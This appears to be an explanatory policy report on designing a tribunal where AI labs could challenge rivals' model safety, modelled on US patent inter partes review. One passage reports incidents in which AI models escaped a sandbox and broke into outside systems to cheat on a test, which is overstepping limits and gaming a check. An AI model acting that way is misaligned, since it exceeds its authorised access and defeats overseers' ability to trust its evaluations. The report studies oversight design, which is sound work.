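# Designing a tribunal for AI labs' challenges to the safety of rivals' models

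## What is an inter-lab safety challenge, and why is it being proposed?

An inter-lab safety challenge is a formal claim that one AI lab brings before a tribunal, alleging that another lab's model is unsafe. Labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms. The lab that brings the claim is called the challenger, and the lab whose model is in dispute is called the respondent. The tribunal can be a court or any other body that hears both sides and gives a ruling that binds them.

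No tribunal exists to hear AI labs' challenges to the safety of rivals' models. The idea grows out of Elon Musk's suggestion that rival labs test each other's models before release and raise the alarm if they find a danger. Musk, the founder of xAI, made this suggestion twice in 2026, but he did not propose a tribunal, and nobody else appears to have published a design for one. Designers must therefore draw on precedents in other fields. One precedent with an unusually full record is inter partes review (IPR), a US patent office trial in which anyone but the owner may ask the office to cancel an issued patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers.

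### How a challenge differs from testing, auditing, review and litigation

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for testing in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Such joint testing is voluntary. Each lab decides what the other may see, and neither can make the other act on the results. In a safety challenge, however, the lab whose model is challenged cannot decline, and the case ends with a ruling from the tribunal.

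An inter-lab safety challenge differs from a third-party audit because the challenger sells a competing product. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants labs to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Such an auditor observes how a company works and has no accusation to prove, whereas a challenger makes a specific accusation and has a commercial interest in winning. That interest gives the challenger a reason to fund the investigation, but it also gives everyone else a reason to distrust the result, so a challenge needs a neutral judge.

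In a government review, officials have to find a model's safety problems themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking labs to voluntarily let the government examine unreleased models. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement for approval before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. In an inter-lab challenge, a competitor looks for problems using its own experts and computers, and the tribunal judges between two accounts of what the competitor found.

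An ordinary lawsuit also has two sides and a judge, but the court decides whether the defendant broke a legal duty. US federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show that they were injured themselves. A lab that believes a rival's unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen has suffered no such injury. Musk has fought OpenAI in court, but over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. The safety of a particular model is a different kind of question, which courts seldom see in this form.

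### Musk's two proposals

Musk proposed the first version in an interview that *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026. He wanted the leading labs to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and to give competitors a week or two with each new model before release. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the government would act only if a company was not working to fix a flagged problem. Musk said this should begin "immediately". He reasoned that an official without deep technical knowledge can hardly tell whether a model is fit for release, whereas competitors have that knowledge and a motive to keep each other honest.

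Musk meant to include Chinese developers. Labs would report the risks they found to the authorities in Washington and Beijing, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026). The plan went well beyond existing practice even among American companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that does not include xAI, but they do not show each other unreleased models.

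The proposal soon looked more urgent. Musk recorded the interview on a Monday, and later that week OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model of frontier-level ability, was released the same summer with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and modify it. No developer can recall such a model after release, which is the best argument for examining models beforehand.

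Musk returned to the idea on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. This time he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies as participants. He said labs would have "competitors grading your homework and raising the alarm if they see concerns" instead of marking their own work. The tests might check whether a model helps users develop biological or nuclear weapons, or deliberately deceives people, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026).

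Accounts of the September version differ on whether the companies would use shared tests or their own, which would matter a good deal in a dispute. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a shared "test harness", a common set of safety evaluations that the companies would run on one another's systems. In the partial transcript that 李 gives in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, each company would run its own test tools on the others' models, and Musk also suggests that companies make those tools open source. A developer whose model fails a rival's private test can dispute the test as well as the result, which is harder to do with a shared test that the developer knew about and perhaps agreed to. Shared tests would therefore make a tribunal's work easier, but Musk wanted variety because developers tune models to known benchmarks, and a model may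 learn to pass a test without becoming safer.

In the transcript, Musk also addressed the worry about theft. Rivals would reach the model through an API, the interface through which outside programs send it questions and receive replies. If a tester tried to copy the model by training another on its answers, this should be visible in the logs. He thought that none of this had to wait for legislation, although Congress might eventually create a regulator. He pointed to the American film industry, which set up its own ratings system when threatened with government censorship.

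### How the other labs answered

Lab leaders talked that week mostly about slowing down and about outside evaluators, and much less about testing by rivals. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came closest to rejecting the premise. He argued that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if it does not. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also thought market forces were enough. The July incidents are some evidence against this view, because OpenAI and Anthropic had the same incentives and their models still broke into other organisations' systems.

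Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch such a body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but objected to leaving control with "a handful of entities". His objection applies at least as strongly to a system in which the same few companies bring the challenges, answer them and write the tests.

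OpenAI was the most open to working with competitors. It and Anthropic had nearly agreed to stress-test each other's AI, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff evidently thought the law was less clear, since they proposed a narrow exemption for labs that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats. A tribunal might ease this difficulty, because a neutral body's ruling that a lab should hold back a product invites less suspicion of a cartel than an agreement among competitors.

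Musk's plan looks harder to carry out with Chinese labs than with American ones. The Banks-Schiff exemption would also cover information about Chinese companies' attempts to extract data from American ones, which makes it awkward to give those Chinese companies early access. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that experts thought a sweeping AI agreement between the two governments unlikely. A first tribunal would probably have to begin with American labs.

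Two months later, on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, an interviewer asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices. He replied that he did not know whether its approach was safe, and that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). A remark like that is easy to make and gives the rival nothing specific to answer. A formal challenge would require the doubter to name a danger and provide evidence of it.

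### The missing step

If a competitor raises the alarm, the developer may fix the problem, and the system has worked. If the developer ignores the alarm, the July version of Musk's proposal brings in the government. But the developer may also reply that the test was badly built, that the alarming answer contains nothing a textbook doesn't, or that the finished product's filters would have blocked it. Musk's proposals have no step for handling such a reply, which is the response to expect whenever a launch is at stake.

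Read literally, the July version would send disputes to the government, because a developer that disputes a problem is not working to address it. But Musk wanted to keep the government at a distance because he doubts that officials can judge such things. His plan would give them the hardest cases, in which two expert companies have examined the same model and disagree. Press accounts of the September version don't identify anyone who would have to act on an alarm. By contrast, in the American film industry, Musk's own example, a board of parents rather than rival studios rates films, and a producer who disagrees with a rating can take it to an appeals board.

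Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, sees a similar gap in outside testing generally. Testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Bogen told Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Those tools include measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks, a duty to repair deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. A tribunal could receive the report of a failed check and, if it had the power, order the repair. It would still have to get measurement standards from elsewhere or develop them case by case.

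Anyone setting up such a tribunal would have to settle the following:

- What counts as "unsafe"? The yardstick could be a law, the respondent's own published commitments, or a test that the tribunal frames for itself.
- How much of a secret model may a competitor inspect in order to make its case?
- Which side has to prove its case, and how convincingly?
- Which complaints deserve a full hearing?
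- How quickly must a decision come, and may the respondent release the model in the meantime? When Musk first spoke, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models within the past month.
- What would stop a lab from bringing weak challenges to delay a competitor, or from keeping quiet about a real danger in the hope that competitors will return the favour?
- Who sits on the tribunal, what may it order, and who can overturn it?

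### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is one side's duty to establish a fact, and that side loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Most civil cases use "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and American law has a standard in between, "clear and convincing evidence".

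The outcome of a challenge can depend on which side has the burden of proof and how high the standard is. In a hypothetical case, a tribunal hears all the evidence and thinks there is a 30% chance that a model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If the challenger has to show that the model would more likely than not give such help, the challenger loses and the model goes on sale. If the respondent has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would not, the respondent loses on the same facts. Cases in this middle range could be common, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability, but a test that finds nothing may mean only that the testers did not ask the right question.

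A tribunal may also need to order interim measures, such as a pause on release, which apply only while the case is running.

### Why patents, and where the comparison fails

Inter partes review is a useful precedent because it has already put many of these choices into practice. The disputes are technical, and the people who decide them need to understand the technology. The challengers are usually competitors of the patent's owner or targets of its lawsuits, so they have a selfish reason to attack and the money to do it well. The patent office has decided thousands of cases, enough to show how challengers behave when a procedure rewards or punishes a tactic. Applying that record to AI requires inference, which is weakest in two places. First, a patent is a fixed text that the owner can amend during the case only by asking, whereas a lab can retrain a model, add a filter or replace the whole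 system in a few weeks, so a ruling may concern something that nobody uses any more. Second, a bad patent that survives review costs competitors and their customers money, and a later case can still cancel it, but an unsafe model that survives may kill people. Rules that suit patents, where mistakes in either direction come down to money, may therefore let through far too many unsafe models.

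## How does inter partes review work?

A US patent ends with numbered claims, each describing one version of the invention. Making or selling a product in the United States infringes the patent if the product has every feature in any one claim. For example, claim 1 of a kettle patent might cover a kettle with a lid, a spout and a thermometer in the handle, while claim 2 covers the same kettle with a whistle added. The owner can lose claim 1 and still sue over claim 2, so a challenger has to attack particular claims.

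To get a patent claim approved, an applicant must persuade an examiner at the patent office that the invention is new and would not have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. Examiners sometimes miss an old document that describes the same invention, and "bad patents slip through", as Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the Supreme Court's *SAS Institute Inc. v. Iancu* (2018).

### What was wrong with the older procedures

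A company could always challenge a patent in federal court, but usually only after the owner had sued it or threatened to. A patent case that runs to judgment typically takes several years and costs over a million dollars in legal fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Patent Trial and Appeal Board and Inter Partes Review* (2024). The court also presumes that the patent is valid unless the challenger shows otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. These obstacles helped "patent trolls", firms that sell no products and own patents in order to demand money, because paying them could be cheaper than fighting them in court.

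The patent office had two procedures of its own. In an ex parte reexamination, which still exists, anyone may ask the office to look at a patent again, but an examiner then reviews the claims with the owner alone. In 1999 Congress added inter partes reexamination, in which the challenger could comment throughout. The examiner still ran the case as an investigation. Challengers could not cross-examine the owner's experts, and the law set no deadline for the office to finish. Until 2002, a challenger who lost could appeal only within the patent office. Congress seems to have had doubts from the start, because the 1999 law ordered the office to report within five years on "possible inequities" in the new procedure.

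The Leahy-Smith America Invents Act, which became law on 16 September 2011, replaced inter partes reexamination with inter partes review a year later. Congress wanted better patents, lower litigation costs and, in the words of a House committee report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "a more efficient system for challenging patents that should not have issued". The most important change was that two opposing parties now gather the evidence and argue the case, and a panel of judges decides between them, much as in a civil court.

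Congress also raised the threshold for starting a case from a "substantial new question of patentability" to a reasonable likelihood that the challenger would win. The Act let the Director of the patent office cap the number of trials in each of the first four years, in case too many petitions arrived at once. A new AI tribunal could copy that precaution, since nobody can predict how many challenges labs would bring.

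### Who may file, and on what grounds

SAS Institute, a software company, used the procedure to challenge a software patent owned by ComplementSoft. It asked the office to cancel all 16 of the patent's claims.

Under the U.S. Code's *Inter Partes Review* chapter, a petitioner does not have to show that the patent has harmed or will harm it. For patents filed under the current rules, the petitioner must wait until nine months after the grant, a period in which a related procedure, post-grant review, allows challenges on wider grounds. A company that the owner has sued for infringement must file within a year of receiving the complaint, and a company that has already sued to have the patent declared invalid cannot file.

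The petitioner may argue only that a claim is not new or that it is obvious, and may prove this only with older patents and printed publications. If a catalogue from 1990 shows a kettle with a lid, a spout and a thermometer in the handle, claim 1 of the kettle patent is not new. If the catalogue shows an ordinary kettle, and a magazine from the same year shows a saucepan with a thermometer in the handle, the claim may still be obvious, but the petitioner would have to explain why a skilled designer would have combined the two.

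Other objections have to go to court. A petitioner cannot argue in an inter partes review that the patent describes the invention too vaguely, or that the inventor had been selling the kettle for years before applying. The second argument would require invoices and witnesses whose memories might conflict, whereas judges can compare a catalogue with a claim directly. Limiting the grounds is probably a large part of why the patent office can decide a case in a year. An AI safety tribunal would find it harder to limit its cases this way, because much of the evidence about a model comes from running it, and two labs can run it differently.

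### What a petition must contain

A petitioner must present its case at the start. For each claim it challenges, the petition must state the grounds of attack and the supporting evidence, with copies of the old documents. If the petitioner relies on an expert, it must attach the expert's declaration, a signed statement that typically explains how a skilled person would have understood those documents. The patent office's rules limit the petition to 14,000 words, not counting exhibits.

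The petition must also name every real party in interest, meaning anyone on whose behalf it is filed. A company that pays for a petition and controls it counts as one, according to the USPTO's *Trial Practice Guide* (2019), the patent office's handbook for these cases. Merely belonging to a trade association that files a petition does not make a company one. The names help the judges spot conflicts of interest and stop a company that has lost from trying again through someone else.

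The office publishes the petition, although a party can ask it to seal confidential documents. The owner then has three months to file a preliminary response arguing against a trial. The response is optional, and an owner may prefer to save its arguments for later.

### The decision to open a trial

The Director has three months from the preliminary response, or from its deadline if none is filed, to decide whether to open a trial. The law forbids a trial unless the filings show a reasonable likelihood that the petitioner would win on at least one claim. Even then, the Director does not have to open one, and Directors have denied petitions for reasons unrelated to their strength. The losing party can ask the office to reconsider, but neither side can appeal the finding on likelihood to a court.

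For most of the procedure's history, the Director, a political appointee, let the judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB) decide which cases went to trial. John Squires, who became Director in September 2025, took back that decision, according to *Post-Grant Report*, a review of the field by the law firm Fish & Richardson. The judges still conduct the trials and decide those cases.

In the SAS case, the PTAB thought SAS would probably succeed against some of the claims. It opened a trial on claims 1 and 3 to 10 and refused to consider the other seven. The patent office had given itself this power of "partial institution" in a regulation. After the trial, the PTAB found claims 1, 3 and 5 to 10 unpatentable and upheld claim 4. SAS appealed because it had asked for a ruling on 16 claims and received one on nine.

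The Supreme Court agreed with SAS in April 2018 by a vote of five to four, according to its *No. 16-969* docket. Under the statute, the PTAB must rule on "any patent claim challenged by the petitioner", and Gorsuch read "any" to mean "every". The Director could accept or reject a petition, but could not choose which of the challenged claims to review. The patent office objected that partial trials let judges spend their time on the most promising arguments. SAS replied that the rejected claims would end up in court, so the parties would dispute one patent in two places. Gorsuch found both arguments plausible and left the choice to Congress.

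The PTAB now opens a trial on every claim and every ground in a petition, or on none. One strong argument can therefore be enough to get 15 weak ones tried, but if the PTAB refuses the petition, it tries none of them, including the strong one.

An AI tribunal would face the same choice. A lab might allege in one filing that a rival's model helps users make pathogens, writes malware and deceives people. Under a rule like the one in SAS, the tribunal would have to try all three allegations even if the lab had good evidence only about malware. SAS's argument for such a rule is weaker here, because no court is likely to take up the allegations the tribunal leaves out. Designers could reasonably let the tribunal choose which allegations to try.

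### The trial

When a trial opens, the PTAB issues a timetable that lets each side question the other's witnesses before writing its next brief. The owner goes first. Its lawyers may question the petitioner's expert under oath in a deposition, usually without the judges present. The owner then files its full response with its own experts' declarations. The petitioner questions those experts and files a reply, which the owner may answer.

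The parties can demand little else from each other. In an ordinary American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over internal emails and records through discovery, which accounts for much of the cost. The U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* limits discovery in inter partes review to questioning the witnesses who have given written statements and to whatever else is "necessary in the interest of justice". This limit suits a dispute about published documents, which both sides can already read, but it would suit a safety challenge badly because the respondent holds the model, its usage logs and the internal test results.

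The owner may try to save the patent by changing it. It can file one motion to cancel challenged claims or replace them with new versions, and further motions only in limited circumstances. The new versions cannot be broader than the old ones. The owner of the kettle patent could replace claim 1 with a claim to a particular kind of thermometer that the old catalogue does not show. The petitioner can oppose the new wording.

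Either side may ask for an oral hearing. Lawyers argue before a panel, usually of three administrative patent judges, and may not introduce new evidence or arguments. Throughout the case, the petitioner has the burden of proving that each claim is more likely than not unpatentable.

The parties can also settle, which removes the petitioner from the case unless the judges have already decided it. The two sides must put their agreement in writing and file a copy with the office. If no petitioner remains, the PTAB may close the case or continue to a decision. An AI tribunal would have a stronger reason to continue, since a settlement between two labs does not protect the people an unsafe model might harm.

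### The clock

The PTAB must issue its final written decision within a year of the trial's opening. The Director can extend this deadline by up to six months for good cause, and can adjust it when another petitioner joins the case. The table shows a case's full timeline, with the intermediate dates taken from a sample schedule in the USPTO guide.

| Months after the filing date | Step | What sets the date |
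|---|---|---|
| 3 | Owner's preliminary response | Patent office rules |
| 6 | Decision on whether to open a trial | Statute |
| 9 | Owner's full response and any proposed amendment | PTAB's timetable |
| 12 | Petitioner's reply | PTAB's timetable |
| 13 | Owner's last filing on its amendment | PTAB's timetable |
| 18 | Final written decision | Statute |
| 24 | Latest date for the decision after an extension for good cause | Statute |

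Even without an extension, a petitioner waits a year and a half for a ruling. That is quick for patent litigation, and the ruling usually still matters when it comes because a patent lasts 20 years from the application date. A ruling on an AI model that took as long would often come too late to matter.

### What happens after the decision

A party that loses can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. The losing party can also ask the Director to review the decision, a power the Supreme Court gave the Director in *United States v. Arthrex*.

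Under the U.S. Code's *Inter Partes Review* (2012) chapter, a patent claim that loses in review stays in force until the appeals are over or the time to appeal has run out. The Director then cancels the claim by publishing a certificate. After that, it can't be enforced against anyone, including competitors who didn't take part in the case or help pay for it.

If the claim survives, the result mainly binds the petitioner, which cannot challenge the claim again on any ground that it "raised or reasonably could have raised" in the review. This bar, called estoppel, applies in the patent office, in federal court and before the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe a patent. It also applies to the petitioner's real parties in interest and others closely tied to the petitioner. SAS, for example, could not have challenged claim 4 at the office again using another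 old article that it could reasonably have used the first time. The bar does not apply to a petitioner that settles before the decision.

Other companies can still challenge a patent claim that has survived review. The outcome shows only that one petitioner, with one set of documents, failed to prove its case. A failed safety challenge would deserve the same caution. The respondent could truthfully announce that it had won, and the public might think the tribunal had found the model safe, when it had found only that one competitor's evidence was insufficient.

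### Why the Supreme Court upheld the procedure

Many patent owners disliked inter partes review from the beginning. Some called the PTAB a "patent death squad" and thought it unfair to have to defend a patent before the agency that had granted it. One owner, Oil States Energy Services, argued that the procedure was unconstitutional.

Oil States had a patent on equipment that protects wellheads during hydraulic fracturing, and it sued a competitor, Greene's Energy, for infringement. Greene's defended itself in court and petitioned the patent office for inter partes review. The two cases ran in parallel. The court interpreted the claims in a way that favoured Oil States, but the PTAB found them unpatentable. Oil States then argued that only a federal court, with a jury, could take away a patent.

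The Supreme Court upheld inter partes review by seven votes to two in *Oil States Energy Services, LLC v. Greene's Energy Group, LLC* (2018), decided on the same day as SAS. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a patent is a "public franchise", a privilege that the government grants. Since Congress can let an agency grant patents without a judge, he argued, it can also let the agency reconsider them. Thomas found a precedent in 18th-century England, where the Privy Council, a body of royal advisers, could revoke patents. Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, dissented because he thought that only independent judges should be able to revoke a patent.

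Thomas kept the ruling narrow. Ballotpedia's *Oil States Energy Services v. Greene's Energy Group* notes that he did not decide whether an agency could hear other patent disputes, such as infringement suits. He also warned against reading the decision as a denial that patents are property under the constitutional clauses that protect owners from the state.

This reasoning would give only limited support to a government tribunal for AI. A patent exists because the government granted it, but an American lab does not generally need a government grant to release a model. An agency that stopped a release would be restricting a company's own product rather than reviewing an earlier government decision. Congress could make the two situations more alike by requiring a licence for the most capable models. Labs could also set up a tribunal by contract, and its authority over them would then come from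 their agreement.

### What a case costs

The Director must by law set reasonable fees, considering the total cost of the reviews. Under the fee schedule that took effect in January 2025, a petitioner paid $23,750 to file against up to 20 claims and another $28,125 for the trial.

Lawyers and experts cost far more. *The Cost of Doubling Up* (Layne-Farrar, 2018) cites a 2015 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association that put the median cost of a review at $275,000 through the hearing and $350,000 through an appeal. In 2024, the Congressional Research Service still described the usual cost as hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a case in court.

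A company saves that difference only if the review replaces the lawsuit, and often it does not. Layne-Farrar found that many patent owners faced both, because challengers filed several petitions against one patent and then reused in court the arguments that the PTAB had declined to hear. The study appeared in May 2018, just after the SAS ruling ended partial trials, so this reuse of arguments has probably become less common.

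Labs that challenged each other's models would probably spend more than patent petitioners do, since they would have to pay for testing as well as lawyers, but they could easily afford it. A $50,000 fee makes a small company hesitate to file a weak petition, but it would hardly deter a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

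## How often do patent challenges succeed?

According to official data, challengers won outright in 61% of the cases that the PTAB decided after a trial between October 2025 and March 2026, but in only 17% of all the cases that ended in those six months. The 17% also counts petitions that the patent office refused to try and cases that the parties settled.

The office reports its statistics by fiscal year, and fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. Its totals combine inter partes reviews with post-grant reviews, but mostly describe inter partes reviews. Post-grant reviews made up 5% of filings in fiscal 2025 and 10% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

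### How many petitions lead to a trial

The institution rate is the share of decided petitions on which the USPTO opens a trial. These counts come from its *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025) and *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Trials opened | Petitions denied | Institution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 702 | 504 | 58% |
| 2022 | 769 | 398 | 66% |
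| 2023 | 752 | 375 | 67% |
| 2024 | 740 | 347 | 68% |
| 2025 | 620 | 619 | 50% |
| 2026, first nine months | 314 | 509 | 38% |

The office's breakdown for fiscal 2026 suggests that the drop in the last column came from discretionary denials rather than much weaker petitions. Discretionary denials are made for reasons other than the strength of the petition. The Director considered 681 petitions on discretionary grounds and denied 407 of them. The office decided 416 petitions on "merits or other considerations", opening trials on 314 (75%) and denying the other 102. Many petitions went through both stages, so the 681 and the 416 overlap. Counting each petition once, by its final result, gives 823 decided petitions. Half were denied for discretionary reasons, and only 12% were denied on the merits or other considerations.

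That 75% compares with 66% (620 of 935) in fiscal 2025. Petitions that reached a decision on the merits therefore succeeded more often in 2026 than the year before, while petitions as a whole succeeded less often. Outsiders could not see this difference if a tribunal published only its overall success rate.

IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) compares an institution rate of about 65% in October 2024 with about 37% in February 2026. The rate fell by 28 percentage points, or 43% of its starting value. Someone who read only the headline could easily think it had fallen by 43 percentage points, to 22%.

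Averages can mislead too. In the last three months of 2025, the overall rate was 41%, according to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*. But Squires, the Director, opened trials on 27 of the 196 petitions he decided under a new process, or 14%. The average was higher because judges were still deciding petitions that the office had referred to them under the old process. A company about to file that December would have badly overestimated its chances if it had relied on the 41%.

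The rate has since recovered. From July to September 2026, the office opened trials on 55 of 96 petitions for inter partes review, or 57%, according to Unified Patents (2026), a company that itself files patent challenges. In September alone it opened 17 of 24. These numbers are small and exclude post-grant reviews, so they are not exactly comparable with the table. The people making the decisions have also changed again. *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* (Quinn, 2026) reports that since 16 November, panels of judges rather than the Director have decided whether a petition is strong enough.

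The institution rate also varies by type of patent owner. Over the 12 months to September 2026, it was 46% for patents owned by companies that sell products and 37% for patents owned by firms that do not. AI labs sell products, so the 46% is the closer comparison for a dispute between two of them. The rate also differed by technology in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, at 34% for electrical and computer patents (178 of 523) and 52% for drugs and biotechnology (30 of 58). This gap may reflect ownership more than technology, since two thirds of the high-tech petitions that Unified Patents could classify challenged patents held by firms without products.

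### Seven success rates from one set of data

In the six months to March 2026, 875 petitions ended, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026). The office denied a trial in 458 cases and dismissed another 38, while the parties settled 111. In another 24, the patent owner in effect conceded by asking for judgment against itself. The remaining 244 reached a final written decision. The PTAB ruled against all the claims at issue in 149 of these, some in 46 and none in 49.

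An analyst can calculate at least seven success rates from this, depending on what counts as a success and which cases go into the denominator.

| What counts as a success | Out of | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one claim loses | Final decisions | 195 of 244 | 80% |
| A claim loses | Claims ruled on in final decisions | 3,001 of 4,055 | 74% |
| All claims lose | Final decisions | 149 of 244 | 61% |
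| A claim loses | Claims on which a trial opened | 3,001 of 6,116 | 49% |
| At least one claim loses, or the owner concedes | All petitions that ended | 219 of 875 | 25% |
| A claim loses | All challenged claims | 3,001 of 15,481 | 19% |
| All claims lose | All petitions that ended | 149 of 875 | 17% |

All seven figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a patent owner who thinks the PTAB is a "patent death squad" can quote the 80% and a company that thinks the office protects bad patents can quote the 17%. For an owner whose patent is already on trial, the rates for final decisions are the useful ones. A company deciding whether to pay for a petition also has to allow for the risk that the office will refuse to hear it.

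Even specialists confuse the share of final decisions with the share of all petitions. Rothwell Figg's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB*, a law firm's review of fiscal 2025, says 17% of final decisions went against every claim. By the patent office's counts for that year, the share was 65% (250 of 387). The 17% is those 250 decisions as a share of all 1,470 petitions that ended.

Partial victories and settlements make success rates hard to measure, whichever denominator is used. In the kettle example, a challenger might defeat claim 1 but fail against claim 2, which adds a whistle. The challenger has won everything it needed if its own kettle has no whistle, but it still infringes the patent if its kettle has one. The office records a mixed result in both cases.

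A settlement can mean that the owner gave the challenger a free licence or that the challenger paid a large sum, and the official figures do not show which. Counting all 111 settlements as wins for the challenger would raise the 25% in the table to 38%.

The share of complete victories was steady across the six months. USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26Q1 Outcome Roundup* (2026) gives 75 of 124 final decisions for October to December, which leaves 74 of 120 for January to March. The share fell to 47% in June and July 2026, when no claim survived in 34 of 72 decisions (Klodowski, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026, *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions*). The PTAB ruled against 55% of the claims in those decisions, compared with about 74% over the life of the procedure. The drop may be the start of a trend, but two months of decisions are little evidence. *IPR and PGR Statistics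 for Final Written Decisions Issued in May 2026* (Klodowski, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 71% for May, across 24 decisions.

### Why 17% is not a petitioner's chance of winning

The 875 petitions come from two different filing periods, so the 17% is not the chance that a new petition will defeat every claim. A denial comes about six months after filing and a final decision about 18 months after, so companies had filed most of the 458 denied petitions between April and September 2025, and most of the 244 that reached a final decision a year earlier. Those older petitions had faced much easier screening. Johnson's *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026* reports that the monthly institution rate was down to 24%, 20% and 27% in July, August and September 2025.

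A hypothetical example shows how far this can distort a success rate. A tribunal receives 100 petitions a year and opens trials on 70, each of which takes a year. Challengers win 60% of the trials, so a petition has a 42% chance of success. The tribunal then tightens its screening and opens only 20 trials from the next 100 petitions. That year, it refuses 80 new petitions and finishes the 70 old trials, of which challengers win 42. It reports a success rate of 28% (42 of 150 completed cases), but a petition filed under the old rules had a 42% chance, and one filed under the new rules has a 12% chance if challengers keep winning 60% of trials.

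Something similar probably explains why the rate is still 17%, as it was in fiscal 2025, even though it has become much harder to get a trial.

Grouping petitions by filing date and following each group to the end avoids this problem, but it is slow. Most petitions filed in June 2026 that go to trial will not have a final decision until about December 2027.

### Which cases reach a decision

Challengers are selective about which patents they attack. More than 80% of inter partes reviews run alongside a court case in which the petitioner is also attacking the patent, according to C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a presentation by a group that favours patent owners, citing the patent office. Most petitioners are therefore defending themselves, and a company sued over five patents will probably petition against the two for which it has found the most damaging old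 documents. The office then rejects petitions that seem unlikely to succeed. After both rounds of selection, one would expect challengers to win most trials even before a perfectly neutral panel, so the 61% is not an estimate of how many US patents are bad.

Settlements also affect which challenges reach a final decision. If an old catalogue shows exactly the kettle in the patent, the owner can see that it will probably lose, and a loss would stop it from enforcing the claim against anyone. It has good reason to settle with this challenger and keep collecting from others. Such settlements remove strong challenges before the PTAB can rule on them, which lowers the success rate in final decisions. But a petitioner whose expert does badly under questioning also has a reason to settle, and removing weak challenges raises the rate. The official figures do not show which kind of settlement is more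 common.

The share of cases that end in settlement fell from 25% in fiscal 2025 to 14% in the nine months to June 2026. Part of the fall is arithmetic, since the growing number of denials enlarged the total. Owners may also have become less willing to settle, because an owner who expects the Director to deny a petition has little reason to offer the petitioner anything.

AI labs would select their cases too. A lab would presumably challenge the models that had alarming results in its own tests. If the tribunal found six out of ten challenged models unsafe, that would not mean that 60% of all models are unsafe.

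### How challengers responded to worse odds

Companies filed 1,433 petitions in fiscal 2025 and about 501 in fiscal 2026, a drop of 65%. The 2026 total combines 395 petitions from the first nine months with the 106 that Unified Patents counted from July to September. In April 2026, the slowest month in the PTAB's history, companies filed 20.

The timing suggests that challengers were reacting to policy. Filings collapsed at the end of 2025, after the patent office had discouraged petitions, according to Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups*. The law firm Harness IP's *Post-Grant Challenges at the USPTO* (2026) argues that companies turned to an older procedure, ex parte reexamination, once institution rates fell to between 20% and 30%. Samsung, Apple and Google, long among the heaviest users of the PTAB, now rank among the top requesters of reexaminations.

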